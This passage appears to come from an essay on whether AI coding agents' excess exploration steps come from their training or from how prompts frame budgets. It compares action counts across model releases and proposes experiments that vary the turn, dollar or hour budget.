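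Comparing successive releases of a model is a rougher way to study the effect of training. Using the same simple scaffold, the same tasks and medium effort, Badertdinov and Golubev found that GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 each took about 24 actions per run, while GPT-5.6 Sol took 13. Claude Opus took 47 actions in version 4.6, 33 in version 4.8 and 48 in Opus 5. These totals include editing and testing as well as preparation, but they don't rise steadily as models became more capable. They also don't show which part of training mattered, since releases may differ in size and data as well as in their rewards.

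Zhuo and Liu came closer to the full design by testing four models both with and without a budget. The models explored very different amounts without a budget, but the differences mostly disappeared when they had one and also had to put evidence first. This is an interaction, but the budget may have produced it mechanically, because a target of 12 turns leaves little room for models to differ. A better experiment would use several budgets, including one larger than any of the models needs, and would test checkpoints of one model instead of four models from three developers.

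The effect of a prompt can depend on the model. As an informal example, Cursor's instruction to be thorough helped older models but made GPT-5 search too much. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Fable 5.2, puts its advice on individual models before the general techniques. That advice would be unnecessary if a prompt had the same effect on every model.

Framing and training may not be separate causes, because models learn how to respond to framing. A model that had never learned to follow instructions would have no reason to treat "12 turns left" as a limit. Developers also train some of these responses deliberately. Kotha and colleagues say that OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give clear plans before it starts and regular progress updates as it works. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*, GPT-5.4 was the company's first main model trained to support summarising earlier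 context. An agent that writes a plan at the start of every job may be responding as its developer intended.

This objection is right, so we often can't divide the blame into percentages. In the example with 30 steps, there is no single answer to how many were due to training and how many to the missing budget. But the experiment would still show who can fix the problem. If one sentence about the budget removes most of the excess, a client can add that sentence today. If the excess remains under every reasonable framing, the developer probably has to change the training.

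A learned response to framing may also be narrow. An agent that has practised with limits on turns might ignore an equivalent limit in dollars or hours. Researchers could check this by stating the same budget in each unit. If the agent cut its preparation only when the limit was in turns, it would have learned to respond to a familiar phrase but not to weigh how much of the budget each step uses.
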